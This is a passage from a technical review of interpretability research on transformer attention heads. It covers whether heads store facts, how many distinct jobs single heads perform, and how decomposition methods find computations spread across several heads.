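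Other results suggest that heads often read properties that are already in the stream. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. L22H17, one of the subject heads in Pythia-2.8B, raises "basketball" but no other sport. It attends strongly to the names of basketball players and less to those of other athletes, so its keys distinguish basketball players before its OV circuit acts. Its key matrix might have memorized a list of players, but a shared "basketball" direction at their names would be a simpler explanation. Chughtai and colleagues also cite evidence that a linear map can extract facts from the subject's vector after the MLP layers have enriched it.

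They tested the OV circuits of subject heads on these enriched vectors. L17H2 turned "Roger Federer" into "Switzerland", "The Colosseum" into "Italy" and "The Taj Mahal" into "India". L21H9, which writes sports, turned "The Colosseum" into "fight". This shows what the heads do in use, but the input contains the outputs of 17 or more MLP layers, so the test cannot show whether a head stores a fact or translates one already present in its input.

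In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that passes on a fact from elsewhere in the model. L26H6 raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attends only to the words of the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject, L26H6 raised the same set of sports for every athlete. An earlier head had moved information about the subject to the word "sport", where L26H6 read it. The output of L26H6 alone could therefore suggest, wrongly, that the head stores which sport each athlete plays.

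*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with no MLP layer can answer questions about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations using $R$ heads, one for each relation. The subjects' embeddings store the facts, and each head only selects the part relevant to its relation. A head would therefore appear to store all the capitals, or all the currencies, even though it stores none of them. In another version, an MLP does the selecting instead, with a number of neurons proportional to $R \log N$. When $N$ is large, this is far too few neurons to store a separate answer for each subject.

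### Training models with and without MLP layers

Researchers studying a trained language model have to infer where it stores facts. If they train a model from scratch, they can remove either the attention heads or the MLP layers and see whether the model still learns the facts.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested storage with biographies of invented people, each with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They chose the attributes at random, so a model has to store them because it cannot guess them, and we can count the information exactly. A birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. The birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun add 31.6 bits. The city where the person works adds none, because the employer determines it. With 100,000 people, recording which names exist adds about 10.6 bits per person.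 The total is about 58 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits for all of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 2.9 million parameters would be enough for the 100,000 people. When each fact appeared 100 times, the rate fell to about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, from a study that distinguished memorization from generalization.

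With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with smaller MLP layers, or none at all, stored close to the same 2 bits per parameter. A model without MLP layers must store facts in its attention weights and embeddings, so MLP layers are not necessary for storing facts. They still add a lot of capacity, because they hold two thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 layer. At an equal rate per parameter, removing them would leave room for about a third as many facts in the layer.

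If the 98,304 value and output weights of one GPT-2 small head held 2 bits each, they could store about 12,600 token pairs, compared with 2,270 in the previous section's estimate for random directions. But the measured rate of 2 bits per weight is an average over all the weights in a model, including embeddings that training can adjust to make storage easier. It was also measured in models that had no MLP layers to store facts in, and a model with both heads and MLP layers might use its attention weights differently.

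Nichani and colleagues' models could store facts in either the attention heads or the MLP layer. In their task, a subject and a relation occur at random positions among irrelevant tokens, and a one-layer transformer has to give the answer at the end. One solution stores the answers in the value and output matrices, as described earlier. In the other, the OV circuits together pass on the sum of the subject's and the relation's vectors, and the MLP layer turns this sum into the answer.

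The MLP layer can recognize particular pairs because it is nonlinear. If the token embeddings have unit length and are nearly perpendicular, the sum of the embeddings for "France" and "capital" has a dot product of about 2 with itself and about 1 with the sum for "France" and "currency". A neuron's output can depend on a power of the dot product. The tenth power turns these numbers into roughly 1,024 and 1, so the neuron responds far more strongly to the right pair than to pairs that share only one token with it. A linear OV circuit cannot do this and can only add separate contributions from the subject and the relation.

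Nichani and colleagues proved that a model can store facts in either its attention heads or its MLP layer if the part that stores them is large enough, up to logarithmic factors. They then trained models of various shapes and found that the maximum number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, made from 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could shrink the MLP layer and enlarge the attention layer, or do the reverse, and keep accuracy near 100%. Attention needed a minimum size even when the MLP layer was large, because only the heads can find the subject and the relation among the other tokens.

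Because of this trade-off, transformers probably do not all store their facts in the same place. A developer's choice of layer sizes, or anything that makes one kind of weight easier to train, could change how facts are divided between attention and MLP weights. The experiment varied the capacity of each part and measured accuracy, so it does not show how a model with ample room in both divides the facts between them. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether researchers can locate specific facts in the attention or MLP weights of larger models.

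### Newer models

Most of the experiments on pretrained models used GPT-2, GPT-J or Pythia. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the experiments that block MLP and attention layers on more recent model families and found that the results varied. In most GPT models and in LLaMA 3.1-8B, blocking early MLP layers caused a large drop in the study's measure of recall. In LLaMA 3.2-3B and most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers caused the large drop instead. Among the models DeepSeek distilled, one based on LLaMA 8B depended on early MLP layers, and one based on Qwen 14B depended on early layers of both types.

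The study attributes the second pattern to factual recall in early attention layers. This would contradict the view that MLP layers always store the facts, but the pattern could also arise because early attention has to join the tokens of a name. A model that cannot combine "Michael" with "Jordan" will fail to recall the sport wherever the fact is stored. Repeating the experiment with single-token subjects would help separate the two explanations. The result still shows that we cannot assume findings about GPT-2 hold for current models, even within the LLaMA family.

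Several recent studies build models in which the MLP layer clearly stores the facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) is unusual in measuring whether a transformer uses the facts in its MLP layer or memorizes them in its attention weights. Its score for this, called fact-adaptive accuracy, exceeded 99% after several changes to the architecture. One change fixed the value and output matrices to the identity, so the heads could not store any associations in them. The study shows that these changes are enough to keep the facts in the MLP layer, but not that ordinary transformers keep them there.

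In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), replacing such an MLP layer with one that stored different facts changed up to 10% of a model's facts with an editing score above 0.99. The same replacement would be a good test in an ordinary language model, but nobody knows how to construct an MLP layer for such a model that differs from the original only in its facts.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that small models learned a similar division of labour through training. The models memorized random facts written as ordinary sentences. Their heads learned to signal which sequence the model was reading, in a form that did not depend on position, and the MLP layers used this signal to predict the next token. The study proposes that the MLP layers store the sequences and the heads only identify them. It also found that the heads needed a bottleneck to learn an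 efficient code, so the division may depend on the architecture.

Some theoretical work now assumes that MLP layers store facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds the facts into the MLP layer to make its analysis possible, and reports that MLP layers trained in the usual way behave similarly on its task. This supports the claim that MLP layers can store facts, which earlier experiments had already made likely, but it does not rule out that attention heads also store facts.

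None of these newer studies splits a head's output in a pretrained model into the part that comes from the subject's embedding and the part that comes from earlier MLP layers. The match rates of 30.2% and 39.3% in two older models remain the most direct evidence that trained heads store facts in their own weights, but they were measured without a control for copying. There is stronger evidence that MLP layers supply much of a model's information about a subject, since causal tracing and experiments that cancel MLP outputs both support this. Heads probably also store some associations, but no experiment has measured how many.

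## Whether one head does one thing

Researchers usually name a head after observing it on prompts written for one task. "Name Mover" comes from sentences about one person giving something to another, and "subject head" comes from 106 prompts about facts. Such a name can be accurate for those prompts but describe only a small part of what the head does in ordinary text. The head has little occasion to do anything else on those prompts, and a measurement that tracks only the logit of one answer would miss most other effects. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) label each head by its role on a single prompt and say that they generally don't expect this to be its only role.

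One can test a head's name by taking a broad sample of text, finding where the head is most active, and checking how many of those cases the name explains. Earlier researchers did something like this for successor heads and for L10H7. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released HeadVis, an interactive tool for browsing a head's behaviour across many texts, and used it to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one head with three jobs, two that may each follow one broad rule, and one that they only partly understand.

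### Years, split words and line breaks

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. To see what a head contributes to the character count, they projected its output onto the small subspace where the model represents the number of characters in a line. This projection discards everything else the head writes, so it can't show whether the head does anything else.

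One of the heads that measure line width is in an early layer. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three things:

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Joining split years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Joining split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Linking line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

They then collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the three behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few directions.

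The clusters are weak evidence of separate behaviours. Digits, word fragments and line breaks already differ in the residual stream, so a head that just copied whatever it attended to could also produce separate clusters. Luger and colleagues use the analysis to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them, but they are fairly confident in this case because the clusters agree with the attention patterns and nearly all the examples they looked at fit one of the three behaviours.

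Two findings count against treating years and split words as a single behaviour, although in both cases the head joins pieces of a string that the tokenizer has cut up. First, the features that the head treats as most similar to a feature for years are all about years, not word fragments. Second, when the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. There is no obvious reason why a general rule for joining pieces would stop at 1986.

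Luger and colleagues don't explain the limit. The attention patterns and their analysis of individual examples had suggested that the behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999. Only a systematic check showed that the description "joins split years" is wrong for 13 of them.

### Rhymes and right answers

The usual test for an induction head measures how strongly the head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Luger and colleagues found a head that also does this when the match is only approximate. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before.

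To find out why, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose that the residual stream at the attending position is a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and the stream at the attended position is a sum of features $g_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$. The score is then

$$\sum_a \sum_b \alpha_a \beta_b\; f_a^\top W_{QK}\, g_b ,$$

apart from constants and whatever the features fail to capture. For "gleam", a large term paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". For these heads, "induction" is the right name if we allow for loose matches, and a test that counts only exact repetitions understates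 how often they do it.

The answer-selection head is a harder case. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They found heads that attend to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature, especially when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues looked at one such head in ordinary text. The examples that activated it most included a function for classifying sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The head's OV circuit always copied content from the attended token. Its QK circuit seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use it.

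Principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud, but each kind of text activated a different set of features, so the head might have one job or many similar ones. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content of various kinds, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream.

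A key matrix can merge features because it maps the residual stream to a smaller space. For example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a matrix that adds the two coordinates maps both to 1, so the head can no longer distinguish them.

Some features will also end up close together by chance. The dictionary had 10 million features, and in a head with 128 dimensions, the closest of 10 million random directions to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.45 with it. The related meanings of the closest features are stronger evidence than their closeness, but people have to judge whether the meanings are related.

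As another check, we could compute the term in the attention score that pairs the query feature for multiple-choice answers with the key feature for sentiment. If the term is large, the head responds to relevant content in general; if it is small, the head contains a list of matched pairs, and "one behaviour" only describes what they have in common. We can compute the term from the weights alone, even though the two features never occur together in the texts Luger and colleagues examined.

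Kamath and colleagues found separate pairs of interacting features in a simpler case. When the model had to predict "Sue" after a second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interacted with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. Interactions between features from different pairs were weak.

Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head does one thing, but they aren't fully convinced. They studied only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description precise enough to test. With such a description, they could check every example or have another model flag the ones that don't fit.

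### Cities that don't belong

Another head, in a middle layer, mostly attends between the names of places, people and teams. The examples suggested that it links names that don't belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

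A further test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored the difference would do this about 20% of the time.

The head's vectors suggest how this works. The researchers computed a query for each country from a short phrase naming it and subtracted the average over all countries, then did the same for the cities' keys. The cosine between a country's query and a city's key averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

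The head therefore seems to reduce attention to cities that match rather than increase attention to the one that doesn't. Suppose the four matching cities each get a score of −2 and the foreign city gets 0. If the head can attend only to these five tokens, the softmax gives the foreign city 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%. But an unrelated word with a score of 0 would get as much attention as the foreign city. Ordinary text contains many other tokens, so low scores for matching cities do little to determine where the attention goes.

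That may be one reason the rule is hard to see in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues found that some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places at all, and others linked places in the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of the "a". A table of which tokens attend to which could not have shown this, because the information about Zambia wasn't in the token "a" itself.

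When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. Both results fit the rule. But across the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". The researchers think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

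### How common such heads are

Researchers had already found heads with several behaviours. In 2023, three researchers studied L1H4, a head in a four-layer model without MLP layers. It had acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended to recent tokens in another. They classified about 5 million of its attention patterns, taken from 5,000 texts. Attention to a few recent tokens was the most common pattern, but many patterns fitted none of their categories, including about 87% of those at two kinds of indented line break.

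They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and redirected the head's attention to the start of the text at the position where each behaviour occurred:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a line with more indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions had little effect. The model therefore uses all three behaviours, at least on prompts written to bring them out. The researchers suspected that sharing a head saves parameters, but could not work out how the weights implement the behaviours.

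Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the 12 heads' averaged value vectors into one list of 768 numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each direction $d_i$ that the autoencoder learned consists of 12 slices, one for each head. They measured head $k$'s share of a direction by the length of its slice:

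$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \|d_{i,j}\|} .$$

For each head, one researcher looked at the ten directions with the highest share and at texts that activated them. A head counted as a candidate for doing a single thing only if all ten directions were closely related. Fourteen heads met this standard, so the paper estimates that about 90% of the heads do at least two things.

The estimate depends on how strictly one defines a single job. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions among their ten directions, and counting them as having a single job would lower the estimate to 85%. All ten of L5H10's directions concerned the general topic of the text. The survey classified this head as having several jobs because the topics were unrelated, but context could also be considered its single job.

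The 90% figure could be too low or too high. Ten directions may miss a head's less prominent jobs, which would make it too low. But an autoencoder can also split one job into many directions, and if the researcher didn't recognize what those directions had in common, the figure would be too high. Luger and colleagues point out that this splitting affects copying and succession, because each learned direction can write only one thing.

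Kissane and colleagues checked one head, L10H2, without the autoencoder. Its directions had suggested that it repeats digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and helps to complete web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 hurt performance most on both tasks, which confirms that the head takes part in both. Nobody has run this test on the other 129 heads in the estimate.

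The survey also found that two induction heads, L5H1 and L5H5, behave differently. L5H1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. When the researchers changed real examples so that only one token matched, L5H1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

### Several jobs without overlapping storage

Luger and colleagues argue that even if most heads do several things, they don't necessarily store them in superposition. A neuron that does several things must, but a head can write along more than one direction. For example, suppose a head writes $u_1$ for years and $u_2$ for line breaks. If the two vectors have length one and are perpendicular, a later layer that takes the dot product with $u_1$ gets 1 for a year and 0 for a line break.

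The jobs still share one softmax, so they can compete for attention even when their directions don't overlap. The line-width head probably avoids most of this competition because the current token determines which job it does. The head attends to one kind of token when the current token is a three-digit number, another when it is the end of a word, and a third when it is a line break.

Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head uses superposition, but we can estimate how many dimensions each job needs. To join "776" to "1", the OV circuit only has to pass on that there was a "1", which takes one direction. Measuring lines may take a few more, since Gurnee and colleagues found that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the model's average representation of the character count. Joining words could take far more. If the head passes on which fragment it attended to, such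 as "interpret", it has to distinguish thousands of fragments, and a head usually has far fewer dimensions than that. The fragments' directions would then have to overlap even without the head's other two jobs. On the associative-memory view, the number of behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how a head stores its entries.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) supports part of this argument with models trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence depended on several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Some heads still contributed to more than one factor, so a head can contribute to several factors even when the model has room to represent them separately. The task constrained only the heads' combined output, so the models could divide the work among heads in many ways. How they divided it depended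 on the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

### Splitting a head

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test. They would take a head such as the line-width head, find weights for three new heads that each perform one of its behaviours, and check that the three together reproduce the original head's output. They had not done this for any head when they published HeadVis.

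The new heads must each do one task, as well as reproduce the original output together. We could give three heads the original QK circuit and split the OV circuit into any three matrices that add up to it. Their combined output would be exactly right, but each head might do part of every task. The head for years must also write nothing at line breaks and ordinary split words. Since attention weights always add up to one, in those cases it would need to attend to a token that adds nothing to its output.

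Even a successful split wouldn't prove that the original head did several things. A copying head could be split into one that copies nouns and another that copies everything else, and the pair would pass both checks. To prove that, the split would also have to make the description simpler, for example by giving each new head fewer dimensions and a rule that holds across ordinary text.

A successful split would also help answer the question about storage. If the ranks of the three OV circuits add up to more than the original head's dimension, the directions they read from or write to can't all be independent, so the jobs must share some of them. If the ranks add up to less, the circuits may still overlap, but we could measure the angles between their directions.

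*Beyond Components* divides each attention head into its singular directions and gives each direction a number between 0 and 1. It then searches for numbers that preserve the model's predictions on a task while turning off as many directions as possible. On the indirect object identification task, a small share of the directions was enough to preserve the predictions, including in the Name Mover heads. But the paper tested only narrow tasks, so it doesn't show what those heads' other directions do in ordinary text. It also describes the directions as superposed, although they are perpendicular.

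Bushnaq and colleagues come closer to the proposed test. They divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They trained the pieces so that as few as possible matter on any input, and so that removing the rest, in any combination, does not change the output much. To enforce this, they searched for the removals that changed the output most. But they did not require each piece to stay within one head, and the pieces they found in attention layers typically spanned several.

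## Whether trained models spread computations across heads

Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of attention layers that span several heads. This may be because the model spreads its computations across heads, or only because the method allows a piece to span them. Every search for shared computations has this problem, because researchers replace a trained model's heads with new units and study those units, so their choice of unit limits what they can find. For example, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses units that each read from a single head of the image-and-text model CLIP, to keep the heads from mixing. This method therefore cannot find a unit that responds to two heads at once.

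Other methods let units span heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried several in *Progress on Attention*, including multi-token transcoders and autoencoders trained on value vectors. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention. The methods differ in what a unit is and in what the units must reproduce:

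| Method | One unit | Source of the attention pattern | What the units must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | One direction to read, one to write | A weighted mix of the original heads' patterns | One layer's output |
| Value-vector autoencoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | One direction in the joined value vectors of several heads | None | The value vectors |
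| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (He and colleagues) | One direction to read, one to write | A new pattern, shared by a group of units | One attention layer's output |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | The original heads, using the pieces that remain | The whole model's predictions |

### Units that mix attention patterns

A multi-token transcoder imitates one layer. Each of its units has an encoder, which reads the residual stream $x_j$ at a source position and returns an activation $f_k(x_j)$, and a direction $d_k$ that the unit writes at the destination. The unit also has a weight $m_{k,h}$ for each of the layer's heads. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ in the original model, the transcoder's output at position $i$ is

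$$\sum_k d_k \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_h m_{k,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Bigr) f_k(x_j) .$$

The sum in brackets is the unit's own attention pattern. It is made up of the original heads' patterns, so the transcoder can show which heads move which items but not why a head attends where it does. Anthropic's toy model with five computations in two heads mixed its patterns in the same way, so Jermyn and colleagues treat the transcoder's performance as an indirect test of whether real layers resemble that model.

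Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 units on an 18-layer model and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Many units had readable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. The units for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each unit could use only one head. To reach the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active units. Its units also looked worse, because they more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They describe these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

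The extra units may simply reflect heads that do the same job in varying proportions. Suppose two heads both copy the word "France" to the end of a sentence. In one sentence, they attend to it with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and in another with weights of 0.2 and 0.7. A unit that adds the two patterns gets 0.9 both times. A unit limited to the first head gets 0.6 and then 0.2, so the single-head version needs a second unit for the other head. This doubles the number of units, although each head is an ordinary copying head that we could understand by itself. Some of the extra units may also come from training, since choosing one head for each unit is probably harder to optimize than adjusting a mixture.

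The result is still good evidence that several heads in a layer often move the same item together. Jermyn and colleagues also tried first finding features of the residual stream, without regard to attention, and then assigning a head to each. These features were substantially harder to interpret when they moved through heads. They also gave a similar or worse trade-off between error and number of active units, except when very few units were active. This suggests that what a unit moves and where it moves it should be identified together.

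### Two layers and the size of a unit

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for representations shared between layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the joined value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers at once. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active units as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence of attention representations that extend across layers.

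However, both layers read from the same residual stream, and what earlier layers write there usually remains available to later ones. If the stream at "France" contains a direction for France, the value vectors in both layers can contain it. Two separate autoencoders would each need a unit for France, while a joint one would need only one. If every property appeared in both layers, the joint autoencoder would need half as many units as the separate ones combined, even if the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes. The researchers also picked these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the two probably have more in common than a typical pair. Repeating the comparison with random projections of the stream in place of the value vectors would show how much of the reduction in units comes from the stream alone.

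Shared computations may differ in how many directions they need. A skip-trigram needs only one because it links one source token to one output, while induction needs many because it can copy almost any token. Each transcoder unit writes along a single direction, so induction should appear as a large group of units with similar head weights, and a skip-trigram as a very small group. If computations came in these two kinds, grouping the units by their head weights would give many small groups and a few large ones.

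Jermyn and colleagues found no such division. Group sizes followed a smooth power law no matter how many groups they asked for, and the two-layer autoencoder gave a very similar result. They conclude that attention computations may form a continuum, from those that move a single direction to those that move large parts of the residual stream.

However, the grouping can't separate different computations in the same head. For example, the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three behaviours, and their units would have similar head weights and fall into one group. A large group may therefore be one computation with many directions or several small computations in the same head, and the smooth distribution is consistent with both.

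### Thousands of narrow heads

Each narrow head in Low-Rank Sparse Attention computes attention weights from queries and keys as an ordinary head does, but its value is a single number instead of a vector, and it writes along a single direction. At each position, only the narrow heads with the largest outputs contribute, and training makes the sum of those outputs match the output of the original layer.

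He and colleagues trained these units for every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| New units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

As the last row shows, the units don't attend independently. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units shares the same query and key weights, mainly to save parameters. The group closely resembles an ordinary head in which only some of the 64 output directions are active at a time. He et al. acknowledge that this sharing raises doubts about whether the units can be understood separately, and in some groups the units had no clear connection in meaning.

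Unlike the transcoder, this method learns its own attention patterns. In one test, the units started with the original heads' query and key weights. They left 11.2% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when training could change those weights, and 12.4% when the weights stayed fixed, so that each unit had to use one original head's pattern. The increase of 1.2 percentage points from tying units to single heads looks small compared with Anthropic's factor of two to four. The results may still be consistent, because the increase is in error, while Anthropic's factor is in the number of active units. If error falls slowly as the number of active units grows, closing that gap could require many more of them.

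He and colleagues used GPT-4o to test how easy the units are to interpret. They gave it texts that strongly activated a unit, had it write an explanation, and then had it use that explanation to predict the unit's activity on eight texts, half of them chosen at random. They scored the units' attention patterns in a similar way. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoders on the same layers of Pythia-160M, the new units scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The units are therefore about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. A high score doesn't show that the original model computes with these units, because it measures only how well an explanation predicts a unit's activity.

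He et al. found units that resemble narrower versions of many familiar heads. These include units for succession, copy suppression, name moving and acronyms, and units that attend to the first token. There are separate induction units for last names, for abbreviations, and for words after "and" or "with". One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and it draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, both induction heads in Pythia-160M.

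To find out how many units span heads, He and colleagues divided each unit's output among the original heads and counted the fewest heads that together account for 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and the remaining eighth from more. The paper's main text instead puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, which would match the share from three or more heads.

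These shares may also depend on how the units are initialized. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing each group of units in the subspace that one original head uses. Units that start in one head's subspace might stay there, so this initialization could lead to lower estimates of sharing across heads in the same model.

### One query piece in several heads

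Parameter decomposition is less able to introduce computations that the model doesn't perform, because its pieces must add up to the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with six 128-dimensional heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They allowed 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 were used and an average of 205 mattered at each position.

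The method doesn't favour pieces that stay within one head. In this model, the query matrices of a layer's six heads form one large matrix. Each piece reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a vector with six parts, one for each head's query. It counts as one rank-one piece whether one part is nonzero or all six are. If several heads happen to read the same direction, a single piece can represent all of their readings.

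To see what the pieces do, we can follow one attention score. Let query piece $c$ read the direction $v_c$ and write $u_c^h$ in head $h$, and let key piece $c'$ do the same with $v_{c'}$ and $u_{c'}^h$. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two positions $\tau$ tokens apart. This pair of pieces adds the following to the score from position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$, up to a constant factor:

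$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\;\bigl(u_c^{h\top} R_\tau\, u_{c'}^{h}\bigr)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j) .$$

Adding up all the pairs gives the whole score. Only the middle factor differs between heads.

In the model's second layer, the most frequently used query piece, q:316, matters at 96.7% of positions, and the most frequently used key piece, k:329, matters at 99.8%. In several heads, their contribution is largest when the query and key positions are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart. When the researchers removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece in that layer had no noticeable effect on average attention at any distance. The researchers call this strong evidence that the two pieces produce attention to recent tokens and that this computation is spread across heads.

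The formula allows another reading. Since the two pieces are nearly always active, the outer factors may change little from one text to another. The score then depends mainly on the distance, through a middle factor that each head stores in its own query and key weights. A simplified example with one rotating plane, which turns 40 degrees per token, shows how two heads can respond differently to the same pair of pieces:

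| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| Head B | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Head A attends most to the previous token, and head B to the one before it. Removing the shared query piece would set both rows to zero, even though we could describe what either head attends to without mentioning the other. The experiment therefore shows that several heads depend on the same direction in the stream. It is harder to say whether they carry out one computation together or several similar ones in parallel.

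Bushnaq and colleagues then studied what information these heads move by comparing the subspaces that their OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary most. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that the heads carry largely different information.

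The model may spread attention to recent tokens over several heads because a single head is too narrow. One head can pass on only 128 of the 768 dimensions at the previous token, whereas the five heads that take part, at least weakly, could together pass on up to 640. A model might therefore use several heads even if it had heads to spare, unlike the toy models, in which computations shared heads because there were too few. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that carry out more computations than the number of heads they use, and they say that a computation can span several heads without this happening.

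The same heads also take part in other behaviours. Query piece q:316 also works with k:119, a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention to sentence and clause boundaries, at a different range in each head. L1H4, which hardly takes part in attention to recent tokens, appears to attend to boundaries many tokens back. L1H1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, also attends to boundaries. If attention to recent tokens counts as one behaviour, several heads carry it out together while each also takes part in something else. This does not establish what Bushnaq and colleagues call attention head superposition, because they have not shown that these heads carry out more computations than there are heads.

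Some pieces lie mostly in one head. For example, query piece q:308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with one key piece for "it" and another that mainly responds to "there", so the model attends from the verb back to the earlier word in phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". Most of this happens in L1H3, with a smaller part in L1H5 and almost none elsewhere. Because the method can find behaviours that lie mostly in one head, the wide spread of q:316 is probably not just a side effect of stacking the heads' matrices.

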